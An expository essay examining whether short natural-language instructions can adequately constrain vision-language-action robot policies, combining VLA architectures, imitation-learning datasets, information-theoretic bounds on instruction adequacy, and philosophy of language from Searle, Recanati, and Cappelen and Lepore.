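# Can natural language instructions adequately constrain behaviour in high-dimensional continuous action spaces?

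## Robot bodies, action spaces and policies that take instructions

A person tells a household robot, "bring me the coffee". The request specifies what to fetch and who should get it. It doesn't specify the speed or the route, though a child's train set lies across the shortest one. It also leaves out how hard the gripper may squeeze a paper cup and how far the cup can safely tilt, which depends on how full it is. If someone steps backwards into the robot's path, the request doesn't specify whether it should stop, wait or go round. The speaker didn't think to mention these things because a human helper would handle them unprompted.

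Several companies and laboratories now build robots that take requests of this kind. These robots raise the question of whether a short instruction in natural language can constrain a body that can move in an enormous number of ways, which philosophers of language and scientists who study human movement also ask. An instruction is adequate, roughly, if the behaviour that follows it is acceptable often enough. A sentence carries little information, while a moving robot needs new numbers many times a second. To judge whether the sentence can be enough, we need to know what those numbers are, where they come from, and at which points the words influence them.

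### Degrees of freedom and continuous commands

A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a body can move. A door on its hinge has one. The Franka Panda, an arm common in research laboratories, has seven, one for each rotating joint, and its gripper adds an eighth. A human hand has more than 20. Some robot hands now come close, such as those with 22 that NVIDIA (2026) describes in presenting its humanoid robot model GR00T N1.7.

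A loose object such as a cup has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation. A seven-joint arm therefore has one more joint than it needs to hold a cup in a given position and orientation, and its elbow can swing through a continuous range of positions while the cup stays still. The human body has a far larger surplus, which the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein made a central problem of movement science.

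At every moment, a controller sends the robot's body a command, which is a list of real numbers, one for each part the controller can drive. The action space is the set of all commands it could send. This space is continuous because a joint angle can take any value within its range, whereas a chess player picks from a finite list of moves.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls wheeled robots as they tidy kitchens and bedrooms. Each command to a robot contains 18 or 19 numbers: 12 for the joints of its two arms, 2 for its grippers, 3 for a base that rolls in any direction and turns, and 1 or 2 for a torso that moves up and down and, on one version, forward and back. The robot receives 50 commands a second. They set target positions for the arms and torso and target velocities for the base, and simple feedback controllers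 drive the motors to reach those targets. The system has no trajectory planner or collision check between the model and the motors, so any care the robot takes with a full cup must already be in the targets the model sets.

A trajectory is the whole course of a movement over time. At that rate, a trajectory for twenty seconds of fetching coffee contains 1,000 commands, or at least 18,000 numbers. This count exaggerates the difficulty, since consecutive commands are nearly alike and most random lists of numbers would make the robot thrash about. How much this reduces the real number of choices has to be measured.

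The same instruction also calls for different trajectories on different robot bodies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboTwin 2.0* that a Franka arm usually picks up a can from above, while the Piper, which has fewer joints, does better from the side. "Pick up the can" covers both movements without specifying which one to use.

The policy connects sentence and trajectory. It is the rule that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction it is given, into commands. In current systems the policy is a trained neural network that usually outputs a probability distribution over commands. Researchers write it as π(a | o, ℓ), where a is the action, o the observation and ℓ the instruction. The influence of language can then be defined exactly as how much the distribution over a changes when ℓ changes and o stays the same.

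### From a sentence to a movement

Most robots that take free-form instructions now run a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further until it outputs robot actions (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). What the network learned from the web matters for a request like the one about coffee, because without it the robot recordings would have to contain every kind of mug and every name for it.

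A VLA takes camera images, the robot's joint readings and the instruction as input. It splits the images into patches and the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and represents each as a vector. π0.5 also converts the joint readings into text tokens. The pretrained vision-language network then relates the vectors to one another, so it can connect the word "cup" with the part of the image that shows a cup. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs receive only current inputs. If someone moved the cup ten seconds ago, that affects the next command only if it left a visible trace.

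Before it moves anything, π0.5 writes itself a smaller instruction. Given "put away the dishes", the network first produces a line of text such as "pick up the plate", and only then the commands. Black and colleagues write the whole policy as a product of two parts, where s is the subtask text:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) · π(s | o, ℓ)

The stage that produces the movement does not receive the original instruction ℓ. If a person asks for the coffee to be brought slowly and the subtask text is "pick up the cup", the word "slowly" never reaches the stage that sets the speed.

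A second, smaller set of network weights, which Black and colleagues call the action expert, now produces a short block of continuous commands by a method called flow matching. In training, the developers blend a recorded block of commands, a, with random noise, ω, to get τa + (1 − τ)ω for some τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference ω − a. In use, the network starts from pure noise and subtracts a small fraction of the predicted difference at each step, reaching a usable block of commands after ten steps in π0.5.

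Because the starting noise is random, the same image and words can lead to different movements. This is useful when good movements fall into separate groups. For example, a robot may pass a vase on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths would hit the vase.

GR00T N1.7 follows the same broad plan but passes information between its parts differently. NVIDIA pairs a vision-language network of about two billion parameters with a separate diffusion transformer that generates the movement. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* describes the output as a block of actions produced by a short flow-matching loop. In such designs, which Kadam and Parsa call dual-system, the first network passes internal numerical features to the second, whereas π0.5 passes a readable subtask. A developer can therefore read the subtask π0.5 generated from an instruction before the arm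 moves, but checking how GR00T interpreted an instruction is much harder. The blocks in GR00T N1.7 run to 40 commands, up from 16 in the first version, and each command can hold up to 132 numbers, though a given robot may use far fewer.

The robot then executes the block, takes new images and starts again. Large VLAs output commands in blocks because they can compute only a few times per second, while smooth control needs tens of commands per second. In the simplest arrangement, the arm pauses between blocks while the network computes the next one. Other systems compute the next block while the robot executes the current one, which can cause a jerk where the two blocks don't match. A method called real-time chunking reduces the jerk by making each new block continue the commands that the robot is already committed to. According to Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) in *π0.7*, a successor to π0.5,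 the robot often executes only the first part of a block before it replans.

Between updates the robot acts on old information. At 50 commands a second, a block of 40 lasts 0.8 seconds. If the robot runs the whole block, the remaining commands won't change when a person steps into its path or shouts "stop" just after the block begins, unless a separate safety system intervenes. But the policy takes the instruction as input again at every update, so a person can revise it partway through the task.

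*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines the world-action model, a newer family, as one that ties the choice of commands to a prediction of what the robot will observe next. A typical VLA outputs only the commands.

### Learning from labelled demonstrations

Developers train these policies mainly by imitation. A human operator steers the robot through a task with hand controllers while a computer records the images, the joint readings and the commands. Someone attaches a sentence to the recording. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ so that the recorded commands become as probable as possible, given the images and the sentence:

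maximise the average of log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) over all recorded examples

The formula measures only likeness to the recordings, so it has no term for spilled coffee or a frightened bystander. If every operator carried cups upright at a moderate pace, the network will tend to do the same, even though no label mentioned it. If some operators rushed and others crept, all under the label "bring the cup", the network cannot use the label to tell the two styles apart. The demonstrators' habits, good or bad, therefore fill in much of what an instruction leaves open.

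In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2021) developed an early form of this approach, in which a simulated arm with eight degrees of freedom took commands that people typed in their own words. They labelled less than 1% of the recorded movement with language, and the arm learned most of its skill from the rest by trying to reach states shown in images from the recordings.

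*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used collection of 76,000 successful demonstrations on real robots, about 350 hours of movement, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings. All use the seven-joint Franka arm, at 15 commands a second. Operators listed the tasks that each new scene allowed, and the recording software then prompted them with one at random. Crowd workers, working independently, later labelled each recording with up to three instructions for training.

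A label of this kind is written after the movement and only has to be true of it, while an instruction comes first and has to pick the movement out from everything else the robot might do. For example, a crowd worker who watches an arm lift a full cup and keep it level can correctly write "put the cup on the shelf" without mentioning that the cup stayed level.

*MolmoAct2* (2026) trains on a filtered version of DROID with 74,604 recordings and 17,758,044 frames, an average of about 238 frames, or 16 seconds, per recording. With seven joints and a gripper, each recording holds some 1,900 command values but comes with only one to three short sentences of instruction. The usual practice is to provide even less language, a single label per recording.

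The labels are short partly because language serves mainly to identify the task in most policies of this type, as Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Instruct Your Robot*. "Open the drawer" does that well enough, but it leaves out where things are, when the gripper should make contact and what posture the arm should take. Cost is a weaker reason for short labels than it used to be. A large set of demonstrations takes thousands of hours of skilled operators' time, but a vision-language model can now write a caption of several sentences in seconds, for less than a cent.

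Some of the missing detail is also hard to put into words. Ai and colleagues mention the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt, and note that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. The π models before π0.7 received only a short description of the task. For π0.7, the developers added labels for each recording's length, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake, along with images of how the scene should look a little later. A user can then request a fast, careful performance through the labels instead of describing it in words.

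### The test suites

Much of the evidence on whether robots do what people tell them comes from simulation, where researchers can repeat the same scene thousands of times. VLA developers most often report results on LIBERO, a suite that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots keep learning new tasks. It has 130 tasks, each with an instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Three groups of ten tasks each vary one thing: the location of the bowl that the robot must move, the object, or the goal. In the goal group, the objects and their layout stay the same, so only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. The other 100 tasks mix all these kinds of variation.

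In LIBERO, a run succeeds and ends as soon as the scene meets a set of logical conditions, such as the drawer being open or the bowl being on the plate. A robot that sets the bowl down softly and one that first drags it across the table can therefore receive the same score. A similar test for the coffee request would check only that the cup arrived.

RoboTwin 2.0, from Chen and colleagues, covers 50 tasks for two-armed robots, on five different robot bodies. A language model writes programs that perform the tasks, and a simulator tests the programs before they generate demonstrations. The suite varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording of the instruction. Some instructions state which arm to use. It leaves out clutter that resembles the objects of the task, so the instructions rarely leave doubt about which object the robot should take, whereas a real kitchen may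 contain several similar objects.

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, object that developers often train and test policies in nearly identical simulated scenes, which can hide how little a policy generalises. Their suite has 120 pick-and-place tasks, each with a scene and an instruction worded in several ways. They test policies whose robot training came only from DROID's real-world recordings, so a policy cannot score well by having memorised the simulator. Besides the outcome, RoboLab records the smoothness and length of the robot's path, any collisions, and any wrong object it grasped along the way, even when the right one ended up in the right place.

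## What it means for an instruction to constrain behaviour adequately

A robot can deliver the right cup to the right person and still scrape the wall on the way. Whether the instruction was good enough depends on what the person would have accepted, how this robot tends to move, and which movements the words rule out. If we express these as sets and probabilities, we can calculate how much an instruction has to narrow the robot's movements.

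### Acceptable, likely and permitted trajectories

Suppose a person in a particular kitchen is about to ask a robot for coffee. Let the acceptable set A contain every trajectory that this person would accept in this situation after seeing the movement and its results. A includes quick and slow deliveries, routes on either side of the table, and many ways to hold the cup, but excludes trajectories that end with coffee on the floor or a crushed train set. The person couldn't list the members of A and has probably never thought about most of the conditions that define it.

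The default distribution, p, gives the probability of each trajectory from this robot in this scene before an instruction narrows the distribution. (In a continuous space a single trajectory has probability zero, so strictly p applies to sets of trajectories, or to trajectories rounded to some precision.) If the robot learned by imitation, p reflects its demonstrators' habits and what its cameras show. If there is a cup and a sponge on the counter in front of it, the robot will probably reach for one of them and almost certainly won't swing its arm toward the ceiling, although its motors would allow that.

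Finally, let I be the set of trajectories that the instruction permits. "Bring me the coffee", taken literally, permits every trajectory that ends with the person holding the coffee, including those that spill half of it. The share of the permitted probability that falls on acceptable trajectories is

p(A | I) = p(A and I) / p(I)

and an instruction is adequate at level 1 − ε if

p(A | I) ≥ 1 − ε

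Here ε is the failure rate the person will tolerate. They may accept one failure in 20 with a plastic bottle of water but find one in a million too many with a boiling kettle near a child.

Under this definition, adequacy depends on the agent as well as the words. Suppose that by default a robot brings the coffee acceptably 12% of the time, brings it but spills some 1% of the time, and otherwise does something else. Then p(A | I) is 0.12/0.13, or 92%. If a steadier robot also brings the coffee acceptably 12% of the time but brings it with a spill only 0.01% of the time, the same instruction gives 99.9%. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification in prompts for language models as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The coffee request is underspecified for both robots, because I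 contains trajectories outside A, but at a required level of 99% it is adequate for the steadier robot only.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, formalise an instruction as a partial policy, which designates the right action in some states and leaves the others open. Their simplest simulated listener carries out the designated action if it is available and otherwise picks one at random. That works tolerably in their simulation, where the listener chooses among three mushrooms at a time. A robot arm can't fall back on random commands, so it needs a much better default for whatever the instruction leaves open. Their simulated speakers also stopped using instructions once the listener had more than two choices to make, and instead described which features of mushrooms were good or bad. A person whose robot will meet unforeseen situations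 may likewise do better to explain what matters than to name an action.

### Three ways to fail

p(A | I) predicts behaviour only if the robot interprets the instruction as permitting I and moves within I as it would have by default. A disappointing result can therefore occur because p(A | I) is low, because the robot misinterpreted the instruction, or because it departed from its default behaviour within I.

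An instruction may leave part of the behaviour unspecified. For example, the robot may bring the right cup to the right person but move so fast that it spills the coffee. It followed the instruction, but p(A | I) was too low.

The robot may also misread the words and bring a tin of ground coffee, acting on a different permitted set from the one the speaker intended.

Or the robot may connect the words to the right things but not move accordingly. Its network links "coffee" to the cup, but the arm goes to the sponge because most recordings from kitchens like this one show wiping. Its behaviour stays close to p whatever the instruction.

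These failures need different repairs. Adding "slowly" may stop the slopping. The robot that fetched the tin needs a clearer word, or better training in what words refer to. No rewording will help the robot that always reaches for the sponge. A test that records only success or failure doesn't distinguish these cases, which is one reason π0.5's readable subtasks are useful. If the subtask is "pick up the tin", the robot misinterpreted the request. If it is "pick up the cup" and the arm still goes to the sponge, the fault is in how the robot turns the subtask into movement.

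### Why words cannot single out one movement

Doubts about instructions often begin with a count of the information needed to specify a movement. A robot arm with seven joints, each receiving 20 commands a second, gets 700 numbers in five seconds. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a number with 32 possible levels takes 5 bits, and the whole trajectory takes 3,500. Developers more often use 256 levels, which would raise the total to 5,600 bits.

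Speech carries far less information. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), from the French national research organisation CNRS, describes a study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues of short texts read aloud in 17 languages, with ten speakers for each. Faster languages carry less information per syllable, and all 17 convey about 39 bits a second. Three seconds of speech therefore carry about 120 bits, which allows about 2^120 possible utterances. There are 2^3,500 trajectories, so almost no trajectory can have its own sentence.

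The researchers calculated the information in a syllable from how hard it is to predict from the previous syllable, which doesn't measure meaning. "Fetch the coffee" and "bring me the coffee" count as different messages although they ask for the same thing, so 120 bits is a generous estimate of what three seconds of speech can specify.

The count for movement is much too high, because consecutive commands are nearly alike. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) removes much of this redundancy. It describes each second of a joint's motion as a sum of smooth waves, drops the waves too small to matter, and gives each common combination a single code, or token. For an arm clearing a table, with seven numbers per command and 20 commands a second, this reduced 140 numbers a second to an average of 28 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. At that rate, five seconds of movement take at most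 about 1,400 bits. For two arms folding shirts at 50 commands a second, 700 numbers a second became 53 tokens. One arm's motion took roughly 30 tokens a second in most of the data, however often the arm received commands.

*OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compresses movements further, using a network that turns 32 commands of seven numbers each into eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. At 20 commands a second, five seconds of movement then take about 250 bits, twice what three seconds of speech carry. The reconstruction loses some detail, but policies using these tokens did better in simulation than policies using the other encodings tested. The 250 bits are an upper limit, since some tokens are far more common than others and the scene makes many of them unlikely, but a spoken request plainly doesn't specify a movement in detail.

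Liu and colleagues also trained their network so that the early tokens capture the broad shape of a movement and the later ones refine it. On the LIBERO tasks, policies succeeded 12% of the time with one token per block, 40% with two and 56% with all eight. Two tokens, or about 20 bits per block, were therefore enough for most of the full code's success. With fewer than four tokens, a real arm often failed only at the last precise step, such as getting a ball fully into a cup. These results show that the broad choice of movement takes much less information than the details, but the policy chose its tokens from camera images, so whether words could supply them remains untested.

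### How little an instruction has to supply

A person who asks for coffee will accept any trajectory in A. The important quantity is how far the instruction has to narrow the default distribution before most of what remains is acceptable.

Information theory measures this narrowing. An instruction that leaves only a fraction p(I) of the default probability supplies −log₂ p(I) bits, which is one bit if it leaves half and three if it leaves an eighth. The minimum for an adequate instruction follows in a few steps:

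- The trajectories that are both acceptable and permitted can't be more probable than the acceptable ones alone, so p(A and I) ≤ p(A).
- Dividing both sides by p(I) gives p(A | I) ≤ p(A) / p(I).
- Adequacy requires p(A | I) ≥ 1 − ε, so p(I) can be at most p(A) / (1 − ε).
- Taking logarithms, −log₂ p(I) ≥ log₂((1 − ε) / p(A)).

If the robot does the wanted thing acceptably one time in eight by default, an instruction must supply at least log₂(0.99 × 8) bits, or about 3, to be adequate at the 99% level. If the default rate is one in a million, the minimum is still only about 20 bits. The formula does not include the number of joints or the command rate, so the minimum is the same for a humanoid with 40 joints as for a simple gripper if both are equally likely to do the right thing by default. Whether a complicated robot can have such good defaults is an empirical question.

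An instruction can exceed this minimum bound and still be useless. "Hold your elbow at exactly 31 degrees" rules out nearly everything the robot might do but doesn't help deliver the coffee. An instruction that just meets the bound is adequate only if it permits everything acceptable and very little else.

These bits measure how much an instruction rules out, which has no fixed relation to its length. "Stop" is one syllable and excludes almost every movement. Messages do have to be long enough to distinguish the different things a person might ask for, but this is a mild limit. For example, if the acceptable sets for different requests don't overlap, and each has a default probability of at least one in eight, there can be at most eight requests, and three bits are enough to distinguish them.

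In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) estimated how closely verbs and movements are related. They used 27,271 recordings of a human-controlled robot arm, labelled with free-form instructions, and trained a classifier to predict from the movement which of 17 verbs the instruction contained. The whole movement gave about 1.26 bits of information about the verb, out of a possible 4.1 if all the verbs had been equally common. This measure is symmetric, so the verb also gives 1.26 bits about the movement on average. That is about as much as ruling out 58% of the possible movements, weighted by how likely each was before the verb was known. A better classifier might find a closer relation. Instructions also contain nouns, which probably narrow down the movement more than verbs do when several objects are within reach.

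Once the classifier had images of the start and end of each recording, the movement added only 0.059 bits of information about the verb. In this collection, verbs convey very little about how the arm moves beyond what those images already show. In the coffee example, that leaves the speed and tilt of the cup almost entirely to the robot's defaults.

### How unstated requirements add up

Speed and tilt are only two of the many conditions a movement must meet to belong to A. Suppose the instruction leaves n of these conditions unstated, and a robot following it meets each one independently with probability q. The robot then meets all n with probability qⁿ.

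If a robot meets each of 20 requirements 99% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them 82% of the time. With 100 requirements, the figure drops to 37%. To meet all 100 at least 95% of the time, the robot would have to meet each one about 99.95% of the time. An instruction can therefore fall well short of constraining behaviour adequately even when the robot does very well on each requirement checked separately.

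The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. With 20 requirements, each met 99% of the time, the chance of meeting them all would be 80% if failures never coincided and 99% if they always did. With 100 requirements, it could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. Experiments with language models on text tasks suggest that failures do cluster, at least for requirements stated in the prompt. In *ComplexIF* (2026), all 14 models met several constraints together more often than qⁿ predicts, by 3 percentage points for two constraints and 6 for three, because some tasks were hard in every respect.

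*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that with eight constraints, 15 models met each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight together 5.7% of the time. If each constraint were met independently at the average rate, all eight would be met less than 0.1% of the time. Failures clustering in the same responses can explain only part of the difference, because the average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones account for most of the complete successes. Robots may show similar clustering, because a single fault such as moving too fast can both spill the coffee and dent the door. Some requirements conflict, though, such as keeping the cup steady and delivering the coffee hot.

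An assumption of 99% may also be too optimistic. Yang and colleagues gave language models three kinds of text task, each with 20 plausible requirements, and measured how often the models met requirements that the prompt left out. The models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in only 41% of cases. The figure was 23% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about bad weather. The rule about the toy train is one of these, since it matters only when there is a train on the floor. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well infer more.

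Models can follow requirements less reliably when one prompt states many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of stating everything. GPT-4o and a smaller model met requirements about 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated them one at a time. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0%. Some of the requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell sharply for many that had no obvious conflict with the others. If failures were independent across requirements, GPT-4o would meet all 19 only about 5% of the time.

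### What the model assumes

The definition treats every trajectory as either acceptable or not, and every unacceptable one as equally bad. But spilling a few drops on the saucer is much less serious than scalding someone's hand, so it makes sense to set a separate and much smaller ε for serious harms.

In the model, an instruction also acts as a filter that removes some trajectories and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. A VLA doesn't work like that, because a particular phrase may lead it to imitate the style of the operators whose recordings were labelled with that phrase. For a real robot, the dependable way to estimate the probability of acceptable behaviour is to give the instruction many times, in the situations where people will use it, and count how often the robot behaves acceptably.

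Strong optimisation causes a more serious problem. The calculation holds only while the robot chooses among permitted trajectories roughly as it did by default. Suppose a developer turns "bring me the coffee" into a score for early delivery, and a planner draws permitted trajectories from the default distribution and executes the one with the best score. Suppose 1% of the permitted probability falls on reckless trajectories, all of them faster than any careful one. With one draw, the robot behaves acceptably 99% of the time. With 100 draws, it has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of executing a reckless trajectory, and with 500 draws the chance is over 99%. The instruction, A and p are unchanged, but p no longer describes what the robot does.

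Training a robot to maximise a reward, which is a numerical score, can have the same effect. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on well-intentioned designers whose rewards produced behaviour they didn't want. It also repeats a remark about how hard it is to assign a number to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. A policy that only imitates people mostly stays near the movements people made. The more a developer adds search or training that rewards the literal result, the less protection those human habits provide.

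### Acceptable policies and numerical rewards

Abel and colleagues also start from a set of acceptable behaviours, but they ask how well a reward can convey it. In their setup, a designer has a task in mind and can guide a learning agent only through a reward. In one version, the task is a set of acceptable policies, each a rule that fixes one action for every state of a finite environment. They ask whether any reward that depends only on the current step, and not on the history, makes all the acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse.

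They prove that for some tasks no such reward exists. Their simplest example is the task "always move the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. But a reward that makes all four optimal makes every direction optimal in every square. As *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains, any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is then optimal too, including one that turns at every square.

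The five-word English phrase picks out the four policies exactly. The difficulty comes from the form of the reward, not from how much information it can hold. Using several rewards at once removes the difficulty, since according to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) they can characterise any set of such policies. Other formal languages have gaps as well. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards of this kind with long-run average rewards and with a logic for statements about time, and finds that each of the three fails to express some ordering of policies that at least one of the others can express. So moving from words to a formal objective doesn't guarantee a better description of what someone wants.

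The acceptable set A contains trajectories, whereas Alice's set contains policies. This matters for safety because a policy includes what the agent would do in states that never come up. A robot that would drive into a child can still produce an acceptable trajectory across an empty kitchen. A high p(A | I) in that kitchen therefore shows little about kitchens with children in them, and anyone who calls an instruction adequate has to specify the range of situations they mean.

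### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on instructions can now be put precisely:

1. An instruction permits vastly many movements.
2. Some of these movements are unacceptable.
3. The agent's own coordination and training do not make the unacceptable ones rare.
4. What the agent infers from context does not make them rare either.
5. So following the instruction does not secure acceptable behaviour.

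The count of bits supports premise 1. Premise 2 is hard to deny for any ordinary request, and the philosopher John Searle gave examples of orders that someone could obey literally and still get absurdly wrong. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises alone, because the unacceptable movements could number 2^3,000 and still have a combined probability of one in a billion.

Premises 3 and 4 together supply the missing step, which is that the probability of acceptable behaviour stays below 1 − ε. Premise 3 would be false of a robot whose joints move together in patterns that keep a cup level, or one trained on demonstrations in which nobody tipped a cup. Premise 4 would be false of a robot that sees a sleeping baby in the speaker's arms and infers that it should be quiet. Both premises are empirical claims about a particular agent, a kind of task and a tolerated failure rate.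 They might hold for a two-armed robot carrying soup through a crowded room but not for the same robot putting cans on a shelf.

One reliable robot therefore refutes the claim that instructions never suffice, but it doesn't show that they suffice for other robots or riskier jobs. A sceptic can also argue that failures must be rare across all the unstated requirements combined, so a 1% failure rate on each may be too high.

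### When the words make no difference

A robot can behave acceptably even when the instruction contributes nothing. If a robot has only learned to pick up cups and a single cup is in front of it, its default probability of acceptable behaviour may already exceed 1 − ε. The minimum number of bits the instruction must supply is then zero, so "Pick up the cup" counts as adequate, but an unrelated sentence would too.

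To constrain behaviour, an instruction must also govern the movement, so that changing the instruction while the scene stays fixed produces suitably different behaviour. In information terms, the instruction and the action must share information that the scene doesn't already provide. *LangForce* (2026) points out that this shared information can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the policy has seen the scene. If every kitchen in the training data comes with only one request, the words add no information, and imitation doesn't push the network to depend on them. *CAST* (2025) addresses this by pairing the same moment in a recording with several alternative movements, each with its own instruction.

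Checking the condition requires a counterfactual instruction, which asks for a different feasible task in the same scene. For example, if a cup and a bowl are both within reach, the robot should go for whichever one the person names.

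## What the words of an instruction leave to the listener

Counting bits shows that a short sentence can't single out one movement, but not which movements it permits or how strange some of them are. That depends on what the words mean and what a listener adds to them. Philosophers of language have argued about both for decades, using examples of orders that people give each other, mostly about lawns, cakes and restaurant meals.

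### Cutting the grass with a knife

Suppose a woman tells her assistant to cut the grass, and he stabs it with a knife. She then tells him to cut the cake, and he runs over it with a lawnmower. Searle (1980), in *The Background of Meaning*, argues from cases like these that the assistant has obeyed neither order, even though the woman used "cut" literally both times. Searle also denies that the word is ambiguous. The assistant may know what "cut" means, but he has missed that people mow lawns and slice cakes, which no dictionary lists under the word.

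Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, imagines a customer who orders a hamburger and receives one encased in solid plastic. Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, quotes a later variant in which a customer orders a steak with fried potatoes. She assumes that the steak won't be petrified or set in concrete, and that the waiter won't deliver it to her house, stuff it into her pockets or spread it over her head. She doesn't say any of this, and she isn't hinting at it either, because her order is completely literal.

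Searle argues against the doctrine that the meaning of a sentence fixes the conditions under which it is true or, for an order, obeyed. Defenders of the doctrine make an exception for words such as "I" and "that", which stand for different things on different occasions. Searle thinks the dependence on circumstances goes much further. Someone told to "cut the grass" would usually mow it, but a worker given the same order at a firm that sells turf to people who want a lawn in a hurry must slice it into strips instead. Searle would have no idea what to do if told to cut the sand, although he understands every word of the order and can imagine circumstances that would make it clear.

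### Why further clauses don't close the gap

The woman could try to be more explicit. If she says "cut the grass with a lawnmower", the assistant can still push the mower across the lawn with its engine off, or lower the blades until they tear up the roots. If she adds "all of it, to a height of four centimetres", he can still mow through the flower beds to reach the grass that grows among them, then start on the neighbour's garden. Strictly, a clause that only adds a condition can't allow a movement that the shorter order ruled out. But he has to interpret the added words too, and he needs to know which grass "all of it" covers just as he needed to know how people cut lawns. Each addition therefore creates a new way to follow her wording without doing what she meant.

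Stating the obvious can also mislead. If a customer asks for a steak "not encased in concrete", the waiter has reason to wonder why she thinks the restaurant might serve it that way, and whether she would accept other coverings she didn't rule out, such as plaster.

Searle calls whatever fills this gap the Background. The speaker couldn't write it out as a list of beliefs, because the list would consist of more sentences, and those would need a Background too. Searle borrows an illustration from Wittgenstein, in which a picture of a man climbing a slope could equally well show a man sliding down it backwards. A second picture that explains the first is open to the same doubt. Searle concludes that explanation has to end in something that isn't a picture or a sentence, and that the Background consists largely of habits and know-how. For example, people assume that the floor is solid in the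 sense that they walk on it without hesitation, and they don't need to think about it.

This seems to conflict with a principle Searle had defended in 1969, that a speaker can say whatever she can mean. Searle later maintained that the two are compatible. Recanati argues that they aren't, and that the examples allow only a weaker principle of "local" expressibility. A speaker can state any one of her assumptions but not all of them together, and each time she states one she relies on others.

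The weaker principle is still quite useful to someone giving an order. A customer with a nut allergy can mention nuts, but it is hard for her to know in advance which of her countless assumptions the listener won't share. The regress shows that no finite order excludes every absurd way of carrying it out, but it gives no reason to expect absurd behaviour from any particular listener, since a waiter who never thinks of concrete won't use it.

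### A fixed meaning that permits a great deal

The most direct reply to Searle is that the words have a definite but broad meaning, a position called semantic minimalism. Cappelen and Lepore defend it in *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics* (2004) against Searle and Charles Travis, a philosopher who makes similar arguments. They discuss statements, but most of their claims also apply to orders if we ask whether someone has obeyed instead of whether a sentence is true.

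In one of Travis's examples, a man called Smith has been dieting, and the scale shows 80 kg when he weighs himself naked before breakfast. Later that day a friend tells their colleagues that Smith weighs 80 kg. This seems true, although Smith is wearing a heavy overcoat and has eaten an enormous lunch. At the same moment, Smith is about to enter a lift that can carry only another 80 kg. If someone there says "Smith weighs 80 kg", it seems false, and relying on it could be fatal. The words mean the same thing in both places, so Travis concludes that a sentence's meaning doesn't settle whether it is true.

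Cappelen and Lepore respond by asking what Smith weighs in each case. Anyone who accepts the sentence in the office will agree that Smith weighs 80 kg, and anyone who rejects it at the lift will deny that he does. So in both places, the sentence is true if and only if Smith weighs 80 kg. It is sensible to ask whether to weigh him dressed or undressed, but they see no reason why a theory of meaning should answer that question.

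Some philosophers hold that "steel isn't strong enough" is incomplete until someone adds what the steel is for. Cappelen and Lepore reply that "strong enough to support the roof" still leaves open for how long, at what temperature and with how much steel. If unanswered questions made a sentence incomplete, every attempt to complete it would also be incomplete. Since people do say true things, Cappelen and Lepore infer that a statement can have definite truth conditions and still leave endless questions open. This seems right, and it undercuts any argument that an order must be defective because it doesn't answer every question about how to carry it out.

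Minimalism keeps the meaning fixed but makes it very broad. On Cappelen and Lepore's account, "it's raining" is true whenever it is raining anywhere, so the sentence is true almost every time someone utters it. Similarly, the assistant satisfies "cut the grass" if he cuts any grass by any method, including with a knife. The instruction then permits a definite but enormous set of movements.

Cappelen and Lepore accept that speakers usually say much more than this. Someone who looks out of a window in New York and remarks that it's raining has said something about New York. A professor who announces "I failed no one" has told his student Mary that she didn't fail, though the sentence doesn't mention her. They think the meaning of a sentence need not determine what a speaker says with it, and that listeners use the speaker's intentions, knowledge and history to work that out. To do what the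 woman asked, an assistant has to know what she said in this fuller sense. The gap Searle found between the words and obedience is therefore still there, between the sentence and what the speaker says with it.

Travis replies that Smith can "count as" weighing 80 kg on one occasion and not on another. Cappelen and Lepore respond that this is itself a general rule: the sentence is true on an occasion if Smith counts as weighing 80 kg on that occasion. They see no reason why such a rule shouldn't be part of the words' meaning. They may be right, but a listener who follows the rule must still look to the occasion, not the words, to learn whether Smith counts as weighing 80 kg.

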